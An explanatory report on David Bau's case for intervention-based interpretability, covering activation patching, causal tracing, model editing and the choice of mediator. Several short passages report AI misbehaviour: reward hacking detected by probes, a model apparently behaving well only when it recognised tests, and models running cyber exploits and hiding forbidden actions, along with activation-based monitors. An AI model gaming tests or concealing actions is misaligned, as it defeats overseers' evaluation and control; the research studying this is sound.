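# David Bau's case for causal mediation analysis in interpretability research

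## Why Bau asks for intervention and not correlation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Causal mediation analysis, one of its methods, tests whether an internal part of a network carries the input's influence to the output. The researcher changes the value of that part while the network runs and checks whether the output changes.

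David Bau is an assistant professor at Northeastern University and directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility for experiments on the insides of large models. His laboratory studies the mechanisms that form inside networks trained on text and images. He holds that a claim about how a network works has to pass a test in which researchers intervene on the network. "The Quest for the Right Mediator", which he wrote with first author Aaron Mueller and eleven others, surveys such experiments. It appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026.

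### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way, and a neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector.

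The model's internal states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each point holds one vector, typically of 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. Each layer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the vector at one position using only the information already there.

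A probe is a separate classifier trained to read some property of the input from a model's activations. Bau described an example to Yascha Mounk in June 2026, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Yida Chen, working with Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, trained probes to guess a user's age, gender, education and income from a chat model's activations. The guesses were fairly accurate when the probes read from the right places inside the model.

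### Information present and information used

The probes cannot show whether the chat model uses the user's gender. In a class lecture on 10 February 2026, Bau distinguished between the information about the input that is present in a network and the information the network uses to produce its output. He told the class that information about the input is nearly always present. These networks have so many neurons that almost anything about the input leaves some trace in them. In his experience, the output depends on only a small subset of that information.

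Bau uses an analogy from medicine. Suppose healthy people hold different library cards from overweight people. Someone who saw only the cards could then guess a person's weight better than chance, but giving everyone a new card would not make anyone thinner.

The main example in the lecture uses two prompts, "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of". A capable model completes the first with soccer and the second with basketball. The experimenter runs both prompts, picks one token and one layer, and replaces the vector there in the O'Neal run with the matching vector from the Rapinoe run. Researchers call this activation patching. The O'Neal run then continues, and the experimenter checks whether the answer has moved from basketball to soccer. Repeating this for every token and every layer shows where the swap affects the answer.

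Swaps in most places do not change the answer. Swapping part of the name in the earliest layers fails, which Bau compares to asking about a "Megan O'Neal" nobody has heard of. From roughly the tenth layer, though, swapping one vector at the last token of the name is enough to change the answer to soccer. Near the end of the network, swapping the vector at the final "of", where the model makes its prediction, has the same effect.

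Swapping the vectors at "plays" between the two runs had no visible effect. Bau had thought that by the middle layers the word might have come to stand for soccer-playing in one run and basketball-playing in the other. He is still sure that the vectors differ between the runs, and he guesses that a probe would probably find the sport in them, though he reported no probe at that position. He also said that the information at "plays" is not very causal "on its own". Several parts of a network can do the same job, so a swap that has no effect at one position does not show that the position plays no role.

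A second case from the lecture shows the same gap at a single token. Bau patched the vector for the last token of "Miles Davis" into a sentence about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. When he made the swap at about layer 12, the output of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J changed from cello to trumpet. At the last layer, the swap did nothing. Bau's explanation is that the route to the output has by then moved on to a later token, so whatever the vector still holds about Davis no longer affects the answer.

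### The argument, premise by premise

Bau has not set his case out as a formal argument. His lecture and interview supply the pieces, which fit together as follows.

1. To explain a behaviour is to name its causes.
2. A probe can recover information that the network never uses.
3. So a successful probe does not establish a cause.
4. In an artificial network, a researcher can set any internal value and run the network again.

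Therefore researchers should test claims about mechanism by setting internal values and watching the output.

The claim that explanation means naming causes applies only to explanations of behaviour. Bau told Mounk that most questions about a network come down to "what does it know, and what does it use?" A probe is a reasonable way to study what a network knows. A researcher who says only that a model's activations encode the user's gender is not making a causal claim. Bau asks for intervention when someone says that the model answered as it did *because of* that information.

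Some years before the lecture, researchers studying language tested whether probes recover information that the model does not use. Probing can go wrong in two ways, and the literature has evidence of both.

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored about 97 per cent on parts of speech and about 71 per cent on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer also scored about 97 per cent on parts of speech, but about 93 per cent on the random tags. The larger probe can learn almost any labelling,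 so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar.

Bau introduces students to this problem early. The spring 2026 schedule for his course (Northeastern University, 2026) includes a week on probes and their "methodological pitfalls", with control tasks among the readings. In the interview, he advises keeping the probe simple. If a single neuron took one value for women and another for men, he would consider that very good evidence, though not proof, that the network had learned to encode that distinction.

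Using a simpler probe does not fix the other fault, which matters most for Bau's argument. A probe can find information that is in the activations but that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from models trained on this data, with accuracy well above chance.

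In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT, so that a linear probe could no longer detect them, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much erasing it hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing a property is already an intervention, and the results show that a probe can read two properties equally well even when the model depends on only one of them.

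A successful probe therefore does not establish a cause. Bau still recommends probes for a quick first look at what a model contains. In his course, probing can also follow causal analysis. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, the teaching page that goes with the lecture, has students find the layers and positions that matter causally and then concentrate their probes there.

Being able to intervene does not by itself oblige a researcher to do so, and in most sciences of the mind nobody would insist on it. Bau asks for it mainly because intervening in an artificial network takes so little effort. Neuroscientists can record which of a mouse's neurons were active on one occasion and reactivate them on another, but he estimates that setting up one such experiment takes gene engineering, surgery and about six years of a doctoral student's life. In an artificial network, the equivalent is a single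 assignment in a computer program. The web tool he showed his class ran about thirty of these experiments, one per layer, while the students watched. When the decisive test is this easy to run, researchers have little excuse for resting a causal claim on a correlation.

This argument is persuasive for anyone who can access a model's internal values. It is less useful to outsiders studying a commercial model through its public interface, because they can change only the prompt.

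In an example from the interview, a woman asks a model whether it refused her loan because of her sex, and the model replies that it doesn't know her sex. Developers train models to give answers like that, so the reply is weak evidence. A probe might show that the model does represent her sex, but that representation might not have affected the decision. Bau proposes leaving the application unchanged, flipping only the model's internal representation of her sex, and seeing whether the decision changes. He calls counterfactual questions like this the most exciting thing researchers can do with these models. The experiment depends on finding the right representation to flip, which is itself a hard problem.

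### Earlier experiments on image generators

Bau was working this way before he turned to language models. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) studied generative adversarial networks, whose generator learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. (The survey also cites a 2019 paper by Anthony Bau, who is a different person.) A layer of the generator has several hundred units, and each unit produces a coarse map of activations, high in some regions of the picture and low in others.

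The study's two stages correspond to the two halves of Bau's distinction, correlation and intervention. The team first looked for units whose activity matched a kind of object. They enlarged a unit's map to the size of the finished picture and marked the regions where the unit was most active. A separate program labelled the objects in the picture pixel by pixel. The team then measured the overlap between the unit's regions and each kind of object by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered together. A unit whose regions coincided with trees over many pictures counted as a tree unit.

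A unit's activity might correlate with trees without helping to draw them, so Bau's team forced groups of units to zero, or to a high value, and had the generator finish the picture. Switching off the tree units made a generator of church scenes draw far fewer trees and fill in the buildings behind them. Switching on door units at a spot on a building added a door there, in a size and style that suited the wall, but doing the same in the sky usually had no effect. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off the relevant units removed most of the curtains and people, but only made the tables and chairs smaller and sparser.

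The clearest numbers come from an experiment in repairing a generator of bedroom pictures. Some of its units were most active where the pictures had unrealistic patches, and the team switched off twenty of them. On a standard measure, the distance between generated and real pictures fell from about 43 to about 27, and human judges preferred the repaired pictures about 72 per cent of the time. Switching off twenty random units left the distance at about 43 and the judges evenly split. This comparison makes the result convincing because it rules out the possibility that switching off any twenty units would have had the same effect.

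*Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau, Zhu, Strobelt and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2020) extended the approach to a network that classifies scenes. They ranked the 512 units of one late layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, the top units included one that matched snow. Removing the top four cut accuracy from about 81 per cent to about 64, on a test where guessing gives 50. Removing all but the top twenty left it at about 78. Many of the 492 units removed in that case also matched recognisable things, but the network could nearly do without them for this decision.

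### Does mechanism matter if the tool works?

Correlation is enough for detection. A barometer forecasts storms without causing them, and a probe can likewise detect misbehaviour from a signal that doesn't cause it. For a company that wants an alarm when its model misbehaves, it may not matter whether the signal is also a cause. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, gives an example. Reward hacking is the habit of gaming a test or a reward instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies it and built probes that detect the signal in real time.

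This objection is fair against anyone who thinks all research on model internals must uncover mechanisms. How much it applies to Bau depends on what the tool's makers go on to claim.

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team would now work directly on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by measurable success on test tasks. It urged researchers who share its goals to do the same, but did not call for reverse-engineering to stop.

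The team disagrees with Bau about aims. If the measure is success on a task, a faithful account of causes is worth having only when it helps with the task, and a probe that succeeds needs no further justification. That position does not make correlation evidence of causation, and the team's leading example is itself an intervention. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted from its activations a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent.

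Even so, Bau's standard requires more. Pushing a model along a direction shows that the push changes behaviour. According to Northeastern University's course page, it does not show which components produce the behaviour without the push. That may not matter for a safety audit, but it does matter for explaining how the model recognises a test.

Bau replied publicly within days, after the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop asked for his opinion of the DeepMind post. He later wrote up his answer as *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In it he tells a story about the glassmakers of Venice, whose spectacles were a practical triumph, but it took Galileo's curiosity to point the lenses at the sky. He describes three aims for his laboratory: catching models whose words differ from their internal state, helping people to understand more, and finding out what thinking is. The first is the most pragmatic,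 but he considers the second the most important. The talk defends science without an immediate use, but it does not discuss probes or interventions, so it does not answer the objection about monitors.

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's earlier agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their visible text a poorer guide to problems. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. Such monitors are compatible with everything Bau has said, as long as nobody presents their accuracy as an explanation of the behaviour they detect.

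The other half of the new agenda is closer to Bau's position. Anthropic's models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wants the team to trace such incidents to their root causes, including the features of a situation that "drove" a model's decisions, which is a causal question in Bau's sense. If a probe found that a model had represented its target as a simulation when it launched an attack, the investigators would still have to change that representation, run the episode again, and see whether the attack went ahead.

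## What an indirect effect measures: activation patching and causal tracing

An investigator who changes a representation and reruns the episode is testing a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened under different conditions. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactuals. In his theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. Later writers replaced this yes-or-no test with quantities. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, defined the direct and indirect effects that researchers now measure in neural networks.

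### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose an experimenter changes a prompt from "Miles Davis plays the" to "Yo-Yo Ma plays the" and measures the probability of "trumpet". The total effect is the difference in that probability between the two prompts. Because only the input is changed, the total effect doesn't show which part of the network is responsible. To measure the indirect effect of a part, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and changes only that part's value. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt and holds the part at its old value.

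Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the survey that Bau co-authored, write the indirect effect as:

IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x)

X is the input, and x is the particular prompt. V is the mediator, v is the value it takes when the network processes x without intervention, and v′ is the replacement value. The measure m can be any single number, though it usually comes from the output. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the experimenter sets V to v′ instead of looking for inputs on which V happens to equal v′, since those inputs would differ from x in other ways too.

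A diagram in the same survey subtracts in the opposite order, which flips the sign. In this report, every effect is the measure with the clean value in place minus the measure with the other value in place. The clean value comes from the prompt whose answer the experimenter is tracking, so a positive effect means that the clean value favours that answer, whether the experimenter removed it or inserted it.

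Indirect effects are hard to estimate in medicine. Suppose a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. To isolate that part, a doctor would need to see a patient who takes the drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it. Nobody is both treated and untreated, so epidemiologists must infer the effect from groups of people, using assumptions that no trial can fully check. An experimenter can avoid this problem in a network by running two prompts and patching a value from one run into the other. Bau describes this to his class as a transplant in which the surgeon can clone the patient. The usual names for the two runs, "clean" and "corrupted", imitate medical comparisons of healthy and sick patients.

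### Miles Davis and Yo-Yo Ma, one layer at a time

Bau's Miles Davis demonstration tests every layer of GPT-J. The program saves the vector at "Davis" after each layer. It then runs the Yo-Yo Ma prompt once per layer, each time replacing the vector at "Ma" with the "Davis" vector from that layer and recording the probabilities of "trumpet" and "cello".

The swap produces "trumpet" at around layer 12 but fails at the first and last layers, in different ways. At the first layer, it leaves the probabilities of both instruments near zero, as if someone had asked what "Yo-Yo Davis" plays.

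According to Bau, the information about Davis is at first spread thinly over the tokens of his name. Around layer 12 it gathers at the last of these tokens, and it reaches the output through that token until about layer 20. A student compared later swaps, which fail, to sprinkling cocoa powder on a finished vanilla cake instead of mixing it into the batter, and Bau accepted the comparison.

He also told the class that this was a single trial, and that hundreds more would show whether the effect is systematic. He did not think "trumpet" was an accident, since the model could have output any of some 50,000 tokens. But he could not say whether the vector encoded Miles Davis specifically or just the idea of a trumpet player. Testing a prompt about where Davis was born would help distinguish the two.

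### Quantity, operation and protocol

The indirect effect is a quantity, and activation patching is one way to measure it, by copying activations from one run of the model into another. An experimenter can also measure an indirect effect by setting a neuron to zero. Causal tracing is a patching protocol in which the experimenter corrupts the input with noise and restores clean activations one place at a time. Researchers often use the three terms interchangeably.

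The protocol came out of a 2020 study of gender bias, in which Jesse Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effects of individual neurons and attention heads on a language model's gendered predictions. According to Mueller and colleagues, the study popularised systematically scoring components by their indirect effects.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to factual knowledge. They worked with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 prompts whose facts it knew. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs each prompt in three ways:

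1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts the clean vector back at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute from it.

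The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a location is the right answer's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from about 27 per cent to about 8.5, a total effect that the team gives as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in the middle of the network helped most at the last token of the subject, where the average indirect effect reached 8.7 points at layer 15. This concentration in the middle layers was the new finding. Restoring vectors late in the network at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there.

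The team then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and 1.6 for the attention blocks. Attention had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten layers raised the probability of the right answer by about 8 points.

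The team also tested whether the MLP blocks carried the effect. They restored a clean vector but held the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing the attention blocks made no comparable difference. Bau explains the design with a car that takes someone to the gym every morning. If the person loses weight, you can find out whether exercise is the reason by letting the car come but locking the gym. Researchers now call this method path patching. Bau thinks they may overuse it, because the results are noisy and mean little without a good baseline.

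Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. Some subjects did not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In 2026 Bau told his students that most people believe the hypothesis but that it is "not totally proven".

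Indirect effects are not shares of a total, because two locations on one path can each be credited with the same information. Restoring the last vector at the last token recovers all 18.6 points, because the model reads its answer from that vector. Restoring a vector at the subject recovers 8.7 points, which reach the output through that last vector.

### Choosing the replacement value

The formula does not specify the replacement value v′, and the choice affects what an experiment can find. Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that lead a model to continue "The key" with "is" rather than "are". Mueller and colleagues compare several options for v′.

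Taking the value from "The keys" changes only the grammatical number, so any effect must come from number. The result is precise, but the method misses neurons that help with the task in the same way on both prompts. Somebody also has to write the matched pairs.

Setting a neuron to its average over many inputs removes whatever is specific to the current input. This identifies neurons that affect the output for any reason, including reasons irrelevant to the question being studied. In sentences about dogs, for example, a neuron that detects the word "dog" may affect the verb, though studying it would teach us nothing general about grammar. Setting the neuron to zero is just as unselective and harder to justify, since its resting value may be far from zero. Using noise is similarly unselective, and the results vary from one random draw to the next.

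Some replacements put the network in a state it never reaches on real text. If the output then goes wrong, the cause may be the missing information or the effect of an unfamiliar value on later layers. Replacing a vector with zeros is the most obvious example, but an average of many vectors can also be a vector that no input produces. In causal tracing, the restored vector comes from a run on real text, but the activations around it come from a noised input that corresponds to no text. Meng and colleagues partly checked for this problem by drawing noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors. The total effects were smaller but still large enough to trace.

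A value from a matched prompt is the best choice for studying a specific contrast, because the network does produce that value. But the surrounding activations still come from a different prompt. Ordinary text may never produce a "Davis" vector in the middle of a sentence about Yo-Yo Ma.

### Parts that back each other up, and parts that need each other

A part with no indirect effect may still be important to a network's output. For example, two toy networks might each have internal values a and b, both of which are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. One network outputs the larger of the two, and the other outputs their product.

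| Output | Total effect | Corrupt a or b alone | Restore a or b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 each | 1 each |
| a × b | 1 | 1 each | 0 each |

In the network that takes the maximum, either value is enough, so setting one to 0 doesn't change the output. An experimenter who tested the values one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. In the product network both values are necessary, so corrupting either one lowers the output by 1, and the effects sum to twice the total effect. The results are reversed if the experimenter starts from the corrupted input and restores one value at a time. Each restoration then raises the output by 1 in the maximum network and has no effect in the product network.

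Lewis's definition has the same problem with backup causes, because when two causes are each enough to produce an outcome, the outcome doesn't depend on either one. Aaron Mueller, the survey's first author, argued in a 2024 paper that patching can miss important components for this reason. According to the survey, when researchers disable one attention head in a real model, others can compensate.

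In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller, worked out how far this distorts patching results. They showed that the effect of corrupting a part equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the toy cases the interaction is −1 for the maximum and +1 for the product.

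The result bears on an answer Bau gave in his lecture, when a student asked about patching in the reverse direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Bau replied that "clean" and "corrupted" are only names, and that reversing them would just swap the lines on the chart. The names are arbitrary, but the two directions measure different things and can disagree completely, as they do in the toy networks. Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run, while most current studies insert corrupted activations into a clean run, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Meng's team.

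Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the difference on a circuit in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had mapped by hand. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured effects using the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. One attention head that copies the right name to the output had the largest effect of all 144 heads when restored, about 2.58, but ranked twelfth when corrupted, with an effect of only 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when restored and between 15th and 128th when corrupted.

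Ranking heads by restoration can also fail. Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or pass on information about its position, ranked in the top 26 under corruption, but only one of them did under restoration. These heads supply information that other heads use, so restoring one while the rest of the network stays corrupted has almost no effect.

The effect of corrupting a group of heads was even further from the sum of its members' individual effects. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the gap by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

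The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly to the change, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are alike. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word, ranking the heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of corrupting them and by the effect of restoring them gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.996. On a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.10.

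The team recommends measuring and reporting the interaction rather than trying to remove it. If the interaction is small, the direction of patching hardly matters. A large one suggests that the part's importance depends on the prompt or on other parts, and that a ranking of single parts will probably miss something. This advice is sensible and takes little compute to follow for single heads, but measuring the interaction does not identify the other parts involved. Three of the four misranked backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working, so their interaction must have come from elsewhere. Finding those other parts requires disabling heads in groups, and a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs alone.

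### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues had a second reason for believing that middle MLP layers store facts. They developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They used their traces to decide where to edit, and the edits worked. Bau still presents these successful edits as a third piece of evidence, alongside the traces and the path-patching test. He argues that ROME edits carry over to rephrased questions, and leave unrelated facts unchanged, better than edits made with rival methods.

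If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and using ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, the trace alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent.

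These numbers are slightly weaker evidence because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for a trace to explain. But the team also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In every combination, the trace explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation than the layer did. The clearest positive relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer on a noised input, a task that was designed to resemble causal tracing and has little practical use.

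Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, but they consider where to change the weights to best alter the answer a separate question. Layers add information gradually, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the right token, because ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and models of up to six billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

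The distinction is fair, but it weakens the original argument. If edits succeed at almost any layer, a successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. Bau's comparison with rival methods shows that ROME is a good way to edit, but not that it edits the right place. The traces and the path-patching test do not depend on editing, so Hase's result does not undermine them.

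Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the finding in a footnote, writing that causal localisation does not always identify the best place to edit. They still consider localisation useful for editing, but advise judging a location mainly by how well the edit performs.

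## Choosing the mediator: the survey's central question

Before measuring an indirect effect, an experimenter has to decide what to replace. Meng's team replaced whole vectors and the outputs of whole blocks, so their results could show where a fact passes through GPT-2 XL, but not which of the 1,600 neurons in a vector carry it. Mueller and colleagues build their survey around the argument that the kind of unit a study intervenes on, called the mediator, limits what the study can find. They therefore sort the literature by mediator.

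Earlier surveys sorted interpretability research by technique. They separated circuit analysis, which maps the parts a model uses for a task, from methods that match activations to concepts a person has named. But two studies can use different techniques on the same units, and if both work with neurons, both are limited by the weaknesses of neurons as mediators.

### Two versions of the position

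In the 2024 preprint, Mueller and colleagues gave the name "causal interpretability" to extracting causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. They said it overlapped only partly with mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks. In the 2026 article, they view mechanistic interpretability itself as "equivalent to extracting causal graphs".

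The change is incomplete. The article's first footnote defines mechanistic interpretability as any work that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. A probing study fits that definition without producing a causal graph. The article also keeps the 2024 sentence about partial overlap. The authors are probably recommending a goal for a field whose practice is broader. A preprint with the older wording is still online.

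### What makes a mediator good

Mueller and colleagues judge mediators by four criteria. A sparse explanation uses little of the network, a general one holds for a wide range of inputs, a selective one covers the behaviour in question and as little else as possible, and a faithful one matches what the original model does.

The other criteria for choosing a mediator depend on the study's goal. The survey distinguishes three goals and illustrates them with a model that answers multiple-choice questions.

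| Goal | Example | Further requirement | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain behaviour | Foresee which questions the model will get wrong | People can understand the units | Directions found without labelled data |
| Verify a hypothesis | Test whether truthfulness is a separate concept in the model | Interventions change the output as the hypothesis predicts | Subspaces found by supervised training |
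| Localise and edit | Correct particular wrong answers | The edit works in practice | Layers, blocks, neurons or attention heads |

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this one:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

C is the circuit, the set of units that supposedly produces the behavior. To find m(C), the experimenter sets every candidate unit outside the circuit to its average value and measures the output. M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with all the candidate units set to their averages. If the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 points in the intact model, 0 in the fully averaged model and 3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75.

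A companion measure, completeness, is the model's score when the circuit's activations are replaced with their averages and everything else is kept. It should be near 0. If it isn't, other parts of the model can do what the circuit does.

Researchers now measure faithfulness routinely and sparsity increasingly often. The other criteria are harder to measure. Testing generality takes carefully chosen examples unlike the original ones, and in most studies researchers assume selectivity without testing it. Mueller and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet measure human understandability reliably.

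### From whole layers to directions

A full layer is the coarsest mediator, and replacing all of it reveals very little. Later layers receive only that layer's output across all tokens. Suppose an experimenter runs the Yo-Yo Ma prompt but replaces a layer's entire output with the values from the Miles Davis prompt. The later layers then compute exactly what they would have computed for Miles Davis, and the network gives the Miles Davis answer. The indirect effect equals the total effect at every layer, so measuring it cannot show that one layer matters more than another.

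Bau's swaps avoided this problem by replacing the vector at only one token. Replacing the output of a single MLP or attention block also avoids it, because the network adds that output to a running sum, so information can bypass the block. Layers and blocks are few enough to test quickly, so they are useful for editing or narrowing a search. They do not show how the network encodes a concept, or how to change one concept without disturbing others.

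Neurons are much finer, and a researcher can still list them all. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If one neuron responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of these the model has detected. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which d neurons can represent far more than d concepts if each concept has its own direction in their activation space and only a few are active at once.

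A group of neurons can capture a concept that is spread over several of them, but the number of possible groups doubles with each additional neuron. There are fewer attention heads than neurons, and they show how information moves between tokens. But each head outputs a whole vector, and most heads have more than one role.

A direction combines neurons with fixed weights:

d = α·h₁ + β·h₂ + … + b

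Here h₁ and h₂ are activations, which vary with the input, while α, β and b stay the same. A well-chosen direction can isolate a concept that no single neuron isolates. But there are infinitely many directions, and the weights α and β are not part of the model, so researchers have to learn them. The result may depend on the training run.

A subspace made of several directions can represent richer variables, such as whether one number is greater than another. Finding such a subspace usually takes a specific hypothesis and pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable of interest. The training used to find it may also build in a concept that the model never had.

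Some features may not fit any of these units. Researchers have found networks that encode a feature in a vector's length, regardless of its direction. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, so no single direction identifies the day. Mueller and colleagues want more work on such mediators, which most current methods would miss.

### Searching for the units that matter

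The simplest search replaces each candidate mediator in turn and measures its indirect effect. GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers, each with an output vector of 1,600 neurons, so testing every neuron separately takes 76,800 runs per prompt. Testing every group of those neurons would take about 2 to the power of 76,800 runs.

Gradient methods estimate all the effects together. The program runs the model forwards once, then works backwards to find how steeply the output measure rises or falls with each activation. Multiplying that slope by the difference between the clean and replacement values approximates the indirect effect. The number of passes doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

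The approximation fails when the slope changes between the original activation and its replacement. Suppose the output equals a neuron's activation up to a ceiling of 1. If the activation is 3 and the replacement is 0, the true effect is 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. The integrated gradients method instead averages the slope at several points between the two values. With ten evenly spaced points, it gives 0.9 in this example, but it needs ten backward passes. Mueller and colleagues regard gradient scores as approximations to a causal analysis, not as causal tests themselves.

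Finding directions and subspaces requires training. In a supervised search, the researcher supplies either labels, as for a probe, or a hypothesis about the model's intermediate steps. Distributed alignment search uses such a hypothesis and trains on the results of interventions. Supervised searches are efficient but find only what the researcher thought to look for. One team studying a network trained on the board game Othello looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Later researchers found that the network instead represents pieces as "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", so the color each category refers to switches every turn.

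Sparse autoencoders need no labels. An autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector h in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The first step turns h into a longer list of feature values, f. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training pushes most of the others to zero too. The second step rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions, one for each active feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make the copy, ĥ, close to h. Even for a model with under a billion parameters, training a sparse autoencoder can take more than a day on a high-end graphics processor. With eight features per neuron, the model in the earlier example would have 614,400 features to test one by one, though gradients can again shorten the search.

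Mueller and colleagues call sparse autoencoders correlational because they are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from few features, without testing whether the model uses those features to produce its output. Like a successful probe, a feature may therefore capture information that the model doesn't use, and the survey recommends testing it causally afterwards.

Their patching test with "The key" and "The keys" works as well for an autoencoder feature that seems to track grammatical number as it does for a neuron:

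1. Run the model on "The key" and record the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are".
2. Run it on "The keys" and save the feature's value.
3. Run "The key" again with the feature set to the saved value and everything else in that vector unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to copy. Record the difference in probabilities again.

If the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the feature has an indirect effect of 0.5. If it stays at 0.6, the feature may have no influence on this verb, even if it tracks grammatical number perfectly, or another part of the model may be compensating for the change.

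### How well do sparse autoencoders do?

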